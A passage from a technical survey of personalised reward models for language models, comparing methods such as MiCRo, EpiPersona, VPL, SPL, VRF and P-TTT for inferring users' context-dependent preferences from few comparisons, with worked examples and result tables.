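r_ij = softmax(A_i e_j) · (U_i e_j) + b_j.

The product U_i e_j gives m scores, one from each taste. The product A_i e_j gives m relevance numbers, which the softmax function turns into positive weights that add up to 1. The term b_j is the same for all users. Suppose a documentary scores −1 on a user's horror taste and 2 on their documentary taste, with relevance numbers of 0 and 3. The weights are then about 0.05 and 0.95, and the weighted sum is 1.86 before adding b_j, compared with 0.5 if the weights were equal.

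Kula compared these models with otherwise identical versions that store one vector per user. The measure was mean reciprocal rank, the average of scores that are 1 when the user's actual choice tops the list, ½ when it comes second, and so on. Among models that read a user's history in order, using several tastes raised the average by 10% on film ratings, 17% on books and 26% on Amazon products. A simpler model that stores the tastes directly gained 69% on Amazon, from 0.100 to 0.170, but did not improve on films. A variant that saves storage by deriving all of a user's tastes from one vector did 30% worse than the single-taste model on Amazon. Kula attributes this to the difficulty of fitting the variant, since it can represent everything the single-taste model can. *Multi-Interest Recommendation* (Chen, 2025) surveys the many systems that have since adopted the idea.

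Kula's weights depend on the item. This would be a problem in a reward model, because the model could judge a short answer by the user's taste for brevity and a long answer by the taste for detail, and give both high scores. If the weights depend on the prompt instead, the model judges both answers by the same mixture of tastes.

### How reliable the selector has to be

The coding-and-history user needs two tastes, a brevity weight of +1 for coding and −1 for history. If the selector gives coding a probability of q, the effective weight is

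q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1.

On a coding question, a selector that assigns 90% probability to "coding" gives a weight of 0.8. When one answer is a unit shorter, the model then predicts that the user will choose it with probability 0.69, only slightly below the 0.73 it would predict if the selector assigned 100%. A selector that assigns 50% to each context gives a weight of zero, because the tastes cancel out, and the user again seems indifferent to length. A selector that assigns 90% to "history" gives a weight of −0.8, so the model wrongly favours the longer answer.

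Suppose the selector always commits to one taste and is right equally often on both topics. Its accuracy at predicting this user's choices then equals the share of prompts it classifies correctly. When two thirds of the questions are about coding, a single brevity weight is already right two thirds of the time, so the selector has to be right more often than that to do better. If 90% of the questions are about coding, the threshold rises to 90%. The rarer the second taste, the more accurate the selector must be before storing that taste raises overall accuracy. A developer might still accept a small drop in overall accuracy, because the single weight gets every history question wrong.

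Averaging the weights can also let a strong taste decide the prediction when its context is unlikely. Suppose a user's weight on brevity is +1 for coding and −5 for history, and the selector assigns coding a probability of 80%. The averaged weight is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, so the model predicts that the user will choose the longer answer, although coding is four times as likely as history. Averaging the two predicted probabilities instead gives the shorter answer a probability of 0.59, which is the better prediction of the user's choice. The averaged score may still be better for choosing which answer to give, because this user would mind a short history answer far more than a long coding one.

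A selector can also choose none of the user's tastes. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) describes an assistant with a separate add-on for each style of behaviour. Its selector picks the highest-scoring style from each set of contrasting styles, but only if the score exceeds a fixed threshold. If no style qualifies, the assistant answers with its unmodified base model. A reward model could similarly use the population-only score when its selector is unsure. That score is usually more informative than two tastes that cancel out.

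### Choosing a context first

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, choose a context z in a separate step, then score the responses given both the prompt and z. In their example, the better answer to "Why is the sky blue?" depends on whether the person wants a scientific account or one for a five-year-old.

The two steps can fail separately. Let Δ_z be the true difference between two responses' scores in context z, and p(z) the true probability of that context given the prompt. Hats mark the model's estimates, and Δ without a subscript is the average over contexts. Pitis and colleagues show that

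|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ_z p(z) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ_z |Δ̂_z| |p(z) − p̂(z)|.

The first sum measures mistakes in judging within a context, and the second measures mistakes in identifying the context. In the coding question, suppose the tastes of +1 and −1 are both estimated perfectly and the selector gives the correct context a probability of 90%. The first sum is then zero and the second is 1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.2, which is the shortfall from 1 to 0.8. With tastes of +3 and −3, the same selector produces an error of 0.6. The same uncertainty in the selector therefore produces a larger error when a user's tastes are more strongly opposed.

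To test judgement within a context, Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write a dataset called RPR, short for reasonable preference reversal. Each item has two responses and two criteria, each favouring a different response. In one item, two essays defend pineapple on pizza. The first is better on nutritional and historical fact, and the second on economic impact. A reward model with seven billion parameters was right 51% of the time without a criterion, about chance, and 86.7% of the time with one. After training on similar items, it reached 98.5% with the criterion. The researchers designed the items to be easy to judge once the criterion is known, so accuracy would probably be lower in real contexts.

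Their experiments also showed that a model can receive the right context and fail to use it. When the instructions asked for bad responses to get higher ratings, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct still agreed with the ordinary preference in 86.5% of comparisons on one benchmark. Training on RPR lowered the seven-billion-parameter model's agreement to 29.3% on the same test. A selector is therefore useful only if the scoring model acts on its output. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

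### Shared reward functions and a learned selector

Pitis and colleagues describe each context in words. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, instead learn a set of reward functions from ordinary comparisons, without labels for what each function should measure. A language model turns the text into numbers, K small scoring functions read those numbers, and a selector assigns them weights that depend on the prompt. The penalty for one comparison is

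−ln Σₖ πₖ(x) σ(rₖ(x, y⁺) − rₖ(x, y⁻)).

This averages the probabilities rather than the scores. Each reward function therefore gets most of its training signal from comparisons where the selector gives it weight and it already predicts the choice well, which encourages the functions to specialise.

A second stage adapts the selector, using a small set of comparisons that come with extra text about what the user wants. For each comparison, the algorithm multiplies the weight of reward function k by pₖ^(1/τ), where pₖ is the probability that function assigned to the actual choice, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two functions start with equal weights and assign the choice probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, their new weights with τ = 1 are also 0.73 and 0.27. Shen and colleagues set τ to 0.001 or less, so practically all the weight goes to the function that predicted the choice better.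 The selector then learns to reproduce these weights from the prompt and the extra text.

Their results on RPR show how much accuracy can be lost when a selector chooses the reward function. For each of nine criteria, such as humour and factual accuracy, they measured the accuracy of every reward function on its own. The best function for each criterion averaged 92.1%, though this is somewhat inflated because the best functions were picked using the test data. When the selector chose, after training on 50 examples per criterion, the average was 82.2%, still far above the 65.9% of an ordinary reward model. On creativity, however, the selector did not make good use of the best function, which scored 90.3% on its own. The full model scored about 63%, below the ordinary reward model's 68.1%, and tripling the number of examples raised its score only to 66.7%.

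Shen and colleagues also prove that a single Bradley–Terry model has an unavoidable error if any prompt might come from any of several groups with different preferences. The result doesn't apply to the coding-and-history user, whose prompt determines which taste is active. The proof never uses the Bradley–Terry form of the prediction, so the same minimum error applies to a mixture given only the prompt and the responses. Extra reward functions can reduce the error below this minimum only if the selector also has information about who is choosing or what they want.

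A selector may also give all the reward functions nearly equal weights in every context, so that opposite tastes of +1 and −1 cancel out. MiCRo's first stage includes a penalty that pushes the weights towards equality, to stop one reward function from dominating. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, trained MiCRo on questions from Reddit and found that its weights were almost exactly equal on every prompt.

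Wang and colleagues kept MiCRo's architecture but changed the penalties. The new penalties encourage the model to put most of a prompt's weight on a few reward functions, use all the functions about equally often across the dataset, and make the functions disagree. The Reddit questions came from four broad subject areas, but the model received no subject labels. For each function, the researchers looked at the 50 test questions on which it had the most weight. On average, 84.8% of these questions came from that function's main subject area, compared with 50.3% for MiCRo. Overall accuracy was 70.2%, lower than MiCRo's 72.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the selector, which often didn't give the most weight to the most accurate function on academic and professional questions.

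The specialised functions were easier to recombine. Wang and colleagues trained models on a large general dataset, froze the reward functions and adapted only the selector to one RPR criterion at a time. Accuracy rose by about 14 points with five examples and by 25.8 points, to 72.1%, with 50. MiCRo gained 9.4 points and reached 53.3%. It did worse than in Shen and colleagues' own test, partly because its reward functions had not been trained on RPR. The advantage depends on the training data, though. When Wang and colleagues trained on the LMArena dataset instead, their model reached 79.2%, compared with 78.7% for the same architecture without the new penalties and 80.0% for an ensemble that uses the same weights for every prompt.

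### EpiPersona: a set of tastes from a shared codebook

*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds a set of tastes from each user's own choices. A language model reads a past comparison, with an instruction to infer the lasting preference behind the choice, and outputs a vector. The system replaces this vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a list of vectors that all users share. For PRISM, the codebook has 256 entries. The entries that match a user's past choices make up that user's preference profile, so two people with similar tastes can share some entries and differ in others.

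The system then combines the profile with the current conversation. One version writes a description of what the user probably wants in this situation, and a separate language model uses it to judge which response the user would choose. Another version outputs a score for each response and trains on the Bradley–Terry penalty. In both, the network that reads the profile and the conversation also selects the relevant profile entries. Because there is no separate selector, a wrong selection is hard to detect.

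The instruction asks for preferences that are "transferable across dialogue contexts", so for a user like the coding-and-history one, it could produce one entry for brevity and one for detail without recording which topic each applies to. The vectors may still contain some information about the topic, since the language model reads the whole conversation, but the paper doesn't test this.

The main results on PRISM come from people whose data the system had not seen in training. The ± figures are 95% intervals.

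| Test | Compared with | Rival's accuracy | EpiPersona's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | The same judge with no profile | 56.3% ± 1.3 | 59.4% ± 1.3 |
| Scoring, 3-billion-parameter model | Variational method, the best rival | 58.3% ± 1.8 | 60.2% ± 1.8 |
| Scoring, 8-billion-parameter model | Variational method, the best rival | 58.2% ± 1.8 | 58.5% ± 1.8 |

The judge's improvement of 3.1 points is larger than the uncertainty. The lead over the best rival profiles, which brought the same judge to 57.5%, is 1.9 points, and the intervals overlap. The intervals also overlap in both scoring tests, and the lead almost disappears with the larger model. A second dataset, Arena, had only 284 test comparisons, and its intervals of about four to six points are too wide to rank the methods.

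Zhang and colleagues separated test conversations that resembled the user's past ones from those that did not. EpiPersona's accuracy was 4.3 percentage points lower on the unfamiliar conversations. Accuracy fell by 17.8 points for SynthesizeMe and 14.4 points for PI, two methods that infer written profiles. We would expect this pattern if EpiPersona had separated users' lasting tastes from the situations in which they showed them.

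But a small drop can also come from a low starting point. Zhang and colleagues report that EpiPersona led the best rival by about five points in unfamiliar situations. If EpiPersona lost only 4.3 points and that rival lost at least 14.4, the rival must have led by about five points in familiar situations. EpiPersona therefore seems steadier across situations, but not better in all of them. The paper gives no intervals for these drops.

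It is also unclear how much representing each user by several tastes improves accuracy. Removing the codebook lowered the judge's accuracy on PRISM from 59.4% to 57.6%, but no experiment limits each user to a single codebook entry. The gain could come from sharing entries between users, which would help even if everyone had only one taste. A simpler way of using context, having a language model adapt a written profile to the current conversation, didn't help. Accuracy was 57.1% with the adapted profile and 57.5% with the unadapted one.

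### One user's tastes or several groups of users

A reward model can have several components and still give each user only one taste, as in *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025). The model contains several sets of adjustable parameters, and a selector picks one set based on a vector that describes the user. The selector doesn't use the prompt, so a user gets the same set for coding and for history. This design suits a population with a few distinct groups, and Choi and colleagues tested it on simulated populations with two and four groups.

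| Method | What it stores for one user | What determines the weights | What the components represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of tastes (Kula) | Several taste vectors | The item | One user's tastes |
| EpiPersona (Zhang and colleagues) | A set of shared codebook entries | The current conversation | One user's tastes |
| Context-first (Pitis and colleagues) | Nothing, or a written profile | A stated or inferred context | Possible meanings of a prompt |
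| MiCRo (Shen and colleagues) | Nothing | The prompt and any added text | Groups of people |
| Specialised reward functions (Wang and colleagues) | An adapted selector | The prompt | Kinds of task |
| CoPL (Choi and colleagues) | One vector | The user | Groups of people |

Shen and colleagues define each of MiCRo's reward functions as the preferences of a hidden "subpopulation". Two people who type the same prompt with the same added text get the same weights on these functions, so MiCRo can model a change in preferences between contexts that most people share, but not one peculiar to a single person. It could model a personal change if a developer adapted a separate selector for each user or added the user's history to the text. Shen and colleagues suggest including such history, but the added text in their experiments gives explicit criteria instead.

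Wang and colleagues adapted a selector to individual users, and in principle it could send a person's coding questions to one reward function and history questions to another. But each of their five simulated users had a fixed weighting of ten existing reward models, which is a single taste in the sense of the previous section. Adaptation raised accuracy by 2.5 points to 94.1%, compared with 92.4% for a population-only model. The experiment shows that recombining specialised reward functions can fit a user with one taste. EpiPersona is the only reward model in the table that both stores several tastes for one person and has been tested on real people's choices in different conversations.

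### The data needed for a second taste

Modelling more tastes requires more data from each user. The datasets Kula used averaged about 140 ratings per user for films, 110 for books and 40 for Amazon products, far more than PRISM's handful of conversations per person. The success of mixtures in recommendation is therefore only weak evidence that they would work on the preference data now available for language models.

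Sharing the tastes between users reduces how much has to be learned for each one. With MiCRo or the specialised reward functions, a new user's data only has to adjust the selector. EpiPersona doesn't fit any parameters to a new user, and instead looks up entries for whatever comparisons exist. However, none of these methods can represent a taste that the shared collection doesn't cover. Enlarging the collection can also cause problems. Shen and colleagues found that more reward functions made the selector harder to train, and Wang and colleagues found that the functions became less specialised as their number rose from 10 to 50.

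Inferring from one person's choices *when* they switch tastes is harder still, because chance patterns are easy to find in small samples. Suppose a user picks the short answer in four of six comparisons and the long answer in the other two. A property that is unrelated to the user's taste and present in each prompt with probability ½ will perfectly separate the four comparisons from the two with probability 2/64, or about 3%. A system that tries 20 independent properties like this has a 47% chance of finding at least one perfect but meaningless rule. With twelve comparisons, that chance falls to about 1%.

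A developer can reduce this risk by learning the selector from the whole population and estimating only the tastes for each user. Such a selector works for people who switch tastes in the same contexts as everyone else. It would fail for someone who wants short answers about familiar programming languages and long answers about new ones, unless the system also had a record of which languages that person had already learned.

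## Inferring the profile from a few comparisons

Reward features, shared tastes and selectors all come from earlier users' data. The model must then infer which of the preference profiles it can represent fits a new user, usually using one to twenty comparisons.

### Fitting weights to five choices

The simplest procedure is the one that Shenfeld and colleagues use in PReF, logistic regression on frozen reward features with a penalty on large weights. With brevity as the only feature, the procedure picks the weight w that minimises

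−Σᵢ ln σ(w dᵢ) + w²/2,

where dᵢ says how many units shorter the chosen response was in comparison i. The term w²/2 expresses a prior, an assumption made before seeing any choices. Here it is the standard normal prior, a bell curve of weights centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose the first five comparisons from the coding-and-history user all concern coding, and the user picks the response that is one unit shorter every time. The minimum lies where

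w = 5 / (1 + e^w),

which gives w ≈ 1.18. The model then predicts that the user will choose the shorter of two such coding answers with probability σ(1.18), or 76%. A single comparison would have given a weight of 0.40 and a prediction of 60%, and twenty would have given 2.13 and 89%.

The model makes the same 76% prediction for history questions, where it is wrong, because the sample contained no evidence of the second taste. Measuring the uncertainty of the weight doesn't reveal that taste either. The curvature of the penalty at its minimum gives a standard deviation of about 0.73, so a rough 95% range for the weight runs from −0.2 to 2.6. That range measures how well five choices determine one brevity weight, but not whether the user needs two. If the sixth comparison is about history and the user picks the longer answer, the weight drops only to 0.83, and the model still gives the shorter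 history answer a 70% chance.

With separate weights for coding and history, the same five choices give 1.18 for coding and leave the history weight at zero. The model now predicts 50% on history questions, which at least avoids a confident mistake. Data from earlier users can improve this prediction. If the two weights have a correlation of −0.8 among those users, the best estimate of this user's history weight is −0.8 × 1.18 = −0.94, and the model gives the longer history answer a 72% chance before the user has made any choices about history. The same estimate would be wrong for a user who wants short answers everywhere.

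### Variational Preference Learning

A neural network can learn such patterns from the training users without a developer specifying any correlations. In Variational Preference Learning (VPL), Poddar and colleagues train an encoder network to turn a user's comparisons into a profile. A frozen language model first turns each prompt and response into an embedding. A small network combines the two embeddings of each comparison, then an attention layer merges the results and can give some comparisons more influence than others. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number in a hidden user variable z. These define a distribution q(z | D_u), where D_u is the set of comparisons from user u. To score a new response, the model draws a z from this distribution and feeds it to the reward network along with the response's embedding.

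The encoder and the reward network train together. In the form that Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give, they maximise the average over users of

E_z [ ln σ( r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z) ) ] − β KL( q(z | D_u) ‖ N(0, I) ).

The first term is the Bradley–Terry log-probability of the user's actual choice, averaged over draws of z. It rises when z helps the reward network predict this user. The second term charges for information about the user. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution has moved from a standard normal prior, and β sets the price. For one number with mean μ and standard deviation s, the divergence is

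½ (μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²).

The KL penalty is zero when the encoder outputs the prior and 0.82 when μ = 1 and s = 0.5. Without this penalty, the encoder could give every training user an arbitrary and very precise code, which would not help infer a new user's profile.

The reward network takes both the prompt and z as input, so, as with prompt-dependent reward features, it can represent a preference for short code answers and long history answers if enough training users share it. On larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues also had to repeat each training example four to eight times, each time with a different sample of the same user's other comparisons.

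### Posterior collapse

The objective allows the reward network to ignore z altogether. The network receives the full prompt and response, which is enough to predict every choice that users agree on. Early in training the encoder's output is mostly noise, which encourages the network to disregard it. Once it does, z can no longer raise the first term, and even a tiny β pushes the encoder back to the prior for every user. VPL then becomes a population-only model. Researchers already knew this failure, called posterior collapse, from other models with hidden variables. Kim and Kim report being the first to find it in preference learning.

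Kim and Kim compared a toy dataset, Pets, with a harder one, UF-P. In Pets, every response describes a bird, a dog, a cat or a rabbit. Its two types of user both like birds best and rabbits least, but disagree about dogs and cats. UF-P contains varied prompts and answers that GPT-4 had scored for several qualities, and each simulated user always chooses the answer with the higher score on one quality. UF-P-2 has users who choose by helpfulness or honesty, and UF-P-4 adds users who choose by instruction-following or truthfulness. When Kim and Kim plotted the encoder's output, the two types in Pets formed separate clusters, but in each version of UF-P the types merged into one cluster.

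A smaller β does not reliably prevent this. Kim and Kim measured the share of active units, which are the numbers in z whose mean varies noticeably between users. On UF-P-2, with a reward model of three billion parameters, 0% were active at β = 3 × 10⁻⁷, 88% at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 14% at 3 × 10⁻⁵. On UF-P-4, none were active at any of these values, with either of two model sizes. Active units also do not guarantee better predictions. In the run with 88% active units, VPL predicted 62.4% of choices correctly, compared with 62.3% for a population-only model.

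Kim and Kim expose the collapse with a swap test. They exchange the chosen and rejected responses in every one of a user's comparisons and run the encoder again. The swapped data describe a person with exactly opposite preferences, so a working encoder should produce a very different profile. The three-billion-parameter model passed on Pets, where the mean of z changed sign and the variance stayed about the same. The eight-billion-parameter model's output hardly changed. That model also predicted only 75% of the choices in Pets, against nearly 100% for the smaller one, which fits the idea that a more powerful reward network can more easily do without z. Developers can run the swap test on real users because it doesn't require knowing their true preferences, but an encoder whose output changes after the swap may still have inferred the wrong profile.

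### Swap-guided Preference Learning

Kim and Kim's remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning or SPL, builds the swap into training. It adds a penalty

½ (1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η · ½ (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)),

where μ and ℓ are the encoder's means and log-variances for the real comparisons, and the subscript marks the swapped ones. The cosine is 1 for lists of numbers that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The penalty therefore reaches zero when swapping the choices reverses the means and leaves the log-variances pointing the same way.

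SPL also makes the distribution of z more flexible than a bell curve by passing each draw through a short series of learned shifts and rescalings. Information that reverses under a swap controls the shifts, and information that survives a swap controls the rescalings. Finally, SPL changes the reward network so that z rescales and shifts the response's embedding instead of being appended to it. This lets the model give z more influence when the profile is clear and less when it is vague.

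SPL did not collapse in any of the tested settings. On UF-P-4 it raised accuracy from 57.0% to 61.6% with the smaller model and from 57.1% to 62.2% with the larger one, while adding about 2% or less to training time. On UF-P-2 the gain was only about one point. SPL's advantage on UF-P-4 shrank to 1.2 points when each user supplied only two to four comparisons, with SPL scoring 58.1% and the population-only model 56.9%.

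The swap penalty may matter less than the method's name suggests. With the larger model on UF-P-4, the flexible distribution alone scored 59.1%. Adding either the swap penalty or the new reward network raised this to 62.1%, and using all three together scored 62.2%. The new reward network mattered more when Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the choices to imitate careless users. With the smaller model, the full method still scored 61.4% after this change, but 58.1% without the new reward network.

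### Weights that carry uncertainty

Lee and colleagues' Variational Reward Factorization (VRF) keeps VPL's encoder but uses its output to choose weights on shared reward features. The encoder turns each comparison into a Gaussian distribution and multiplies these together. The mean of the combined distribution is an average of the individual means, weighted by precision, the inverse of variance. If one comparison gives a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, and another gives one with mean 0 and variance 0.25, their precisions are 1 and 4, and the combined estimate is 0.2 with variance 0.2.

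Each reward feature has its own Gaussian in the same space. VRF measures the distance from the user's distribution to each feature's, using both the means and the standard deviations, and gives nearer features more weight. The weights are positive and sum to 1. Since the features' positions come from the whole population, one comparison is enough to produce a complete set of weights, with no fitting for the new user.

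VRF also lowers its confidence when the features disagree. Let m be the weighted average of the score differences that the features assign to a pair of responses, and v their weighted variance. The predicted probability is

σ( m / √(1 + πv/8) ).

Suppose a user has weight 0.9 on a feature that scores the shorter answer 3 points higher and weight 0.1 on one that scores it 3 points lower. The weighted mean difference is m = 2.4 and the variance is v = 3.24. Accounting for the variance lowers the predicted probability that the user prefers the shorter answer from 92% to 83%.

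The user's own variance works less well as a sign of mixed tastes. Lee and colleagues intend it to reflect both scarce data and varied preferences, but the variance of a product of Gaussians depends only on the variances of the Gaussians being multiplied. If their variances are the same, two comparisons that suggest +1 and −1 produce as much certainty as two that agree. A user who chose five short coding answers and five long history answers could therefore get a confident profile halfway between short and long, unless the encoder had learned to mark the individual comparisons as uncertain.

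On PersonalLLM, a dataset of simulated users who each weight ten existing reward models differently, VRF predicted 95.1% of new users' choices in the most diverse version. The population-only model reached 90.5%, and VPL, PAL, LoRe and PReF all did worse. PReF had the widest gap between users in its training data (94.4%) and new users (81.1%). The differences between methods were much smaller on PRISM, which has real participants. For new users, the population-only model scored 60.2% and the best rival to VRF, PAL, scored 60.8%. VRF's lead over PAL was largest, at 1.9 points, with one comparison per user. Other tests on real users have found that adapting to a few comparisons did not help.

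On PRISM, VRF's probabilities were more reliable than the population-only model's. If a model gives many choices a probability of 80%, about 80% of those predictions should be right. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 8.4 points for the population-only model and 2.7 for VRF. On one of two versions of a dataset of Reddit summaries, however, VRF's gap was slightly larger. Lee and colleagues compared VRF only with the population-only model on this measure, so the results don't show whether its probabilities are more reliable than those of other personalised methods.

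### Comparisons in the model's input

A language model can also learn from examples placed in its input, which is called in-context learning, so the user's past comparisons can serve as the profile. The developer puts these comparisons above the new prompt, labels each response in them as chosen or rejected, and trains the reward model to use them when scoring the new response.

In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models use the labels. They reversed the labels on past comparisons and counted how often the models changed predictions that had been correct. They included only reversals after which every simulated user who fitted the new labels would make the opposite choice, so a model that used the labels correctly would have changed its prediction every time. On average, the models changed their predictions in 14% of cases.

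The comparisons did affect the models' predictions. On UF-P-2, including them raised a half-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new prompts was only 53%. The model had apparently memorised incidental clues, such as which questions appeared in a user's history. An explicit instruction to attend to the labels made little difference on UF-P-2 and lowered accuracy on UF-P-4 from 60.5% to 58.8%. Wang and colleagues tested only models of half a billion and one billion parameters, and larger ones may well connect labels with responses more reliably.

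Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, give a theoretical reason for a related failure. They study a simplified attention model that averages the feature differences in the user's comparisons, each signed by the user's choice, and then applies a fixed linear map. When the options differ by one unit on a feature with weight θ, the average approaches tanh(θ/2) as the comparisons accumulate. This is 0.46 for θ = 1 and 0.91 for θ = 3, so tripling the weight only about doubles the average. A map that correctly recovers a weight of 1 therefore estimates a weight of 3 as about 1.96.

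An error like this can change which response the model scores higher, and further comparisons won't correct it. Suppose a user has weights of 3 on brevity and 1 on formality, and the model estimates them as 1.96 and 1. If one response is a unit shorter and the other is 2.5 units more formal, the user prefers the shorter one by 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, but the model scores the more formal one higher by 2.5 − 1.96 = 0.54.

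Sun and colleagues conclude that binary choices are not enough for adapting to unseen users in context, but this is too broad because their proof covers only the linear model. The obstacle is the fixed linear map, since ordinary logistic regression recovers the true weights from the same choices if they are numerous and varied enough.

They propose adding response times, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard model of decision-making, half the average choice (coded as +1 or −1) divided by the average response time equals the difference in reward, so the distortion disappears. They tested this with 42 people choosing between pairs of food gambles. For people held out of training, adding response times raised accuracy from 58.1% to 60.5% with four comparisons and from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16. Response times would be harder to interpret for written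 answers, because a person who takes a minute may just be reading a long answer.

### Brief training at test time

Wang and colleagues' own method, P-TTT, writes the comparisons into a small part of the model's parameters before scoring anything. Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training, as the full name goes, runs the model on each past comparison and records its internal activations at the end of the chosen response, k⁺, and of the rejected one, k⁻. It then changes a parameter matrix W by

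W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ,

where η sets the size of the step and v is a direction derived from the part of the model that computes the reward. The formula gives the update directly, so the method avoids backpropagation, the expensive step in ordinary training.

In the single-layer version that Wang and colleagues analyse, a new response with activations k has its reward changed by

c Σᵢ (kᵢ⁺ − kᵢ⁻) · k,

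with c a positive constant. Responses that resemble the ones the user chose gain reward, and responses that resemble the rejected ones lose it. Reversing every label reverses the adjustment exactly. In the full model, predictions changed in 78% of cases when Wang and colleagues repeated their reversal test.

With four comparisons per user and the half-billion-parameter model, P-TTT compared with other methods as follows.

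| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population-only model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| VPL | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| SPL | 52.7% | 58.8% | 50.2% |
| Comparisons in the input | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

SPL's advantage over the population-only model on UF-P-4 is only 0.4 points here, compared with more than four in Kim and Kim's main tests. The smaller model and the short histories probably both contribute, since Kim and Kim's gain also shrank with two to four comparisons. P-TTT's best result is on UF-P-2, the easiest inference problem. UF-P-2 contains only two types of user, both present in training, so the four comparisons only have to show which type a person is.

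P-TTT's adjustment is a sum over comparisons, so five identical comparisons move the reward five times as far as one. With logistic regression, five identical comparisons raised the fitted weight less than threefold in the brevity example. Wang and colleagues gave every user four comparisons, so they didn't test whether long histories push the rewards too far.

The five coding choices will also raise the reward of short history answers if short coding answers and short history answers produce similar activations in the model. This user needs the two topics to produce very different activations, so that coding choices have little effect on history. None of the three datasets contains users whose tastes switch with the topic, so the experiments don't show how much choices on one topic would affect the other.

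### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

The five coding comparisons were partly wasted, since the fifth said little that the first four had not. A system that can choose its questions should ask where it is least certain. After each answer, PReF updates a matrix

H = βI + Σᵢ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ) dᵢ dᵢᵀ,

where β now sets the strength of the penalty on large weights, dᵢ is the difference in reward features between the two responses in comparison i, and pᵢ is the predicted probability of the user's choice. A possible new question with feature difference d has uncertainty proportional to √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), and PReF looks for the direction in which this is largest. It then steers a language model to write two responses that differ in that direction.

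The rule works well for the user with separate coding and history weights. After five coding choices, H is 1.90 for coding and still 1 for history. A one-unit difference in length therefore has an uncertainty of 0.73 on a coding question and 1.00 on a history question, so the rule selects a history question next. If brevity is a single feature, both questions score 0.73 and the rule gives no priority to history, so it can search for a second preference only if the reward features can already represent one.

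Shenfeld and colleagues found that 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones. VPL can also choose questions, by picking the set of comparisons whose answers should reveal the most about z. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues found that this method performed as well as random selection with half as many questions.

*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) starts from named attributes, such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, each with an existing scoring function. A profile is a set of non-negative weights on these attributes that add up to 1. The paper's method, AMPLe, first treats all profiles as equally likely. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every profile that agrees with the answer by 1 − γ and that of every other profile by γ, then rescales the probabilities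 to add up to 1. It next asks the question whose answer it can predict least well, ideally one that divides the remaining probability in half.

Let w be the weight on brevity in a profile with two attributes, brevity and completeness. The first question offers one unit of brevity for one unit of completeness, so anyone with w above 0.5 prefers the shorter answer. The user picks the shorter answer, and with γ = 0.2, the range above 0.5 now holds 80% of the probability. The median has moved to w = 0.69, so the second question offers one unit of brevity for 2.2 units of completeness. If the user now prefers the more complete answer, the range from 0.5 to 0.69 holds 48% of the probability, up from 19% at the start.

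Because γ is above zero, one careless answer cannot rule out the true profile. AMPLe's update also depends only on which side of the line a profile falls, not on its distance from the line. Oh and colleagues found that estimates could drift towards profiles that put nearly all the weight on one attribute when they used the usual logistic formula. They prove that AMPLe's update converges on the true profile and that the usual update is not guaranteed to. In their simulations, users preferred responses based on AMPLe's profile 76% of the time over responses from a version that asked random questions.

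More attributes make the search harder. Oh and colleagues tested summaries with two, three and four attributes, and the error in the estimated profile after 30 questions grew with each added attribute, though less for AMPLe than for three alternatives. One likely reason is that there are more possible profiles. If weights come in steps of 0.1, there are 11 profiles for two attributes, 66 for three and 286 for four. Even with perfect questions and error-free answers, identifying the right one would take at least 4, 7 and 9 rounds respectively. With four attributes, AMPLe took up to 20 rounds when users were perfectly consistent and up to 40 when their answers were somewhat noisy. Giving a user separate four-attribute profiles for coding and history would square the number of possibilities, from 286 to 81,796, and raise the minimum from 9 rounds to 17.

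Oh and colleagues acknowledge that AMPLe assumes one fixed profile in all contexts. Its tolerance for mistakes becomes a weakness when a user's priorities change with context. Suppose the coding-and-history user faces the same trade between brevity and completeness six times, choosing brevity on four coding questions and completeness on two history questions. With γ = 0.2, the odds in favour of brevity are (0.8/0.2)² = 16 to 1. AMPLe would assign a 94% probability to the user valuing brevity more, treating both history choices as mistakes.

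### Comparisons, computation and uncertainty

The methods differ widely in how long they take to compute a new user's profile. Lee and colleagues timed this step, excluding the time the language model takes to read the comparisons. VPL took 0.2 milliseconds and VRF 0.6, while PAL, LoRe and PReF, which fit weights by repeated adjustment, took 83 to 114. For a million users, that is under ten minutes for VRF and more than 30 hours for PReF. A person answering questions would not notice a tenth of a second, so the number of comparisons is usually the greater burden.

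| Method | Comparisons per new user in tests | Computation per new user | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues) | 5 to 20; 15 chosen ones matched over 40 random ones | Logistic regression, about a tenth of a second | Yes, used to choose questions |
| VPL (Poddar and colleagues) | 1 to 20 | One pass through the encoder, 0.2 ms | Yes, but meaningless after collapse |
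| SPL (Kim and Kim) | As few as 2 to 4 | Encoder runs on real and swapped comparisons | Yes |
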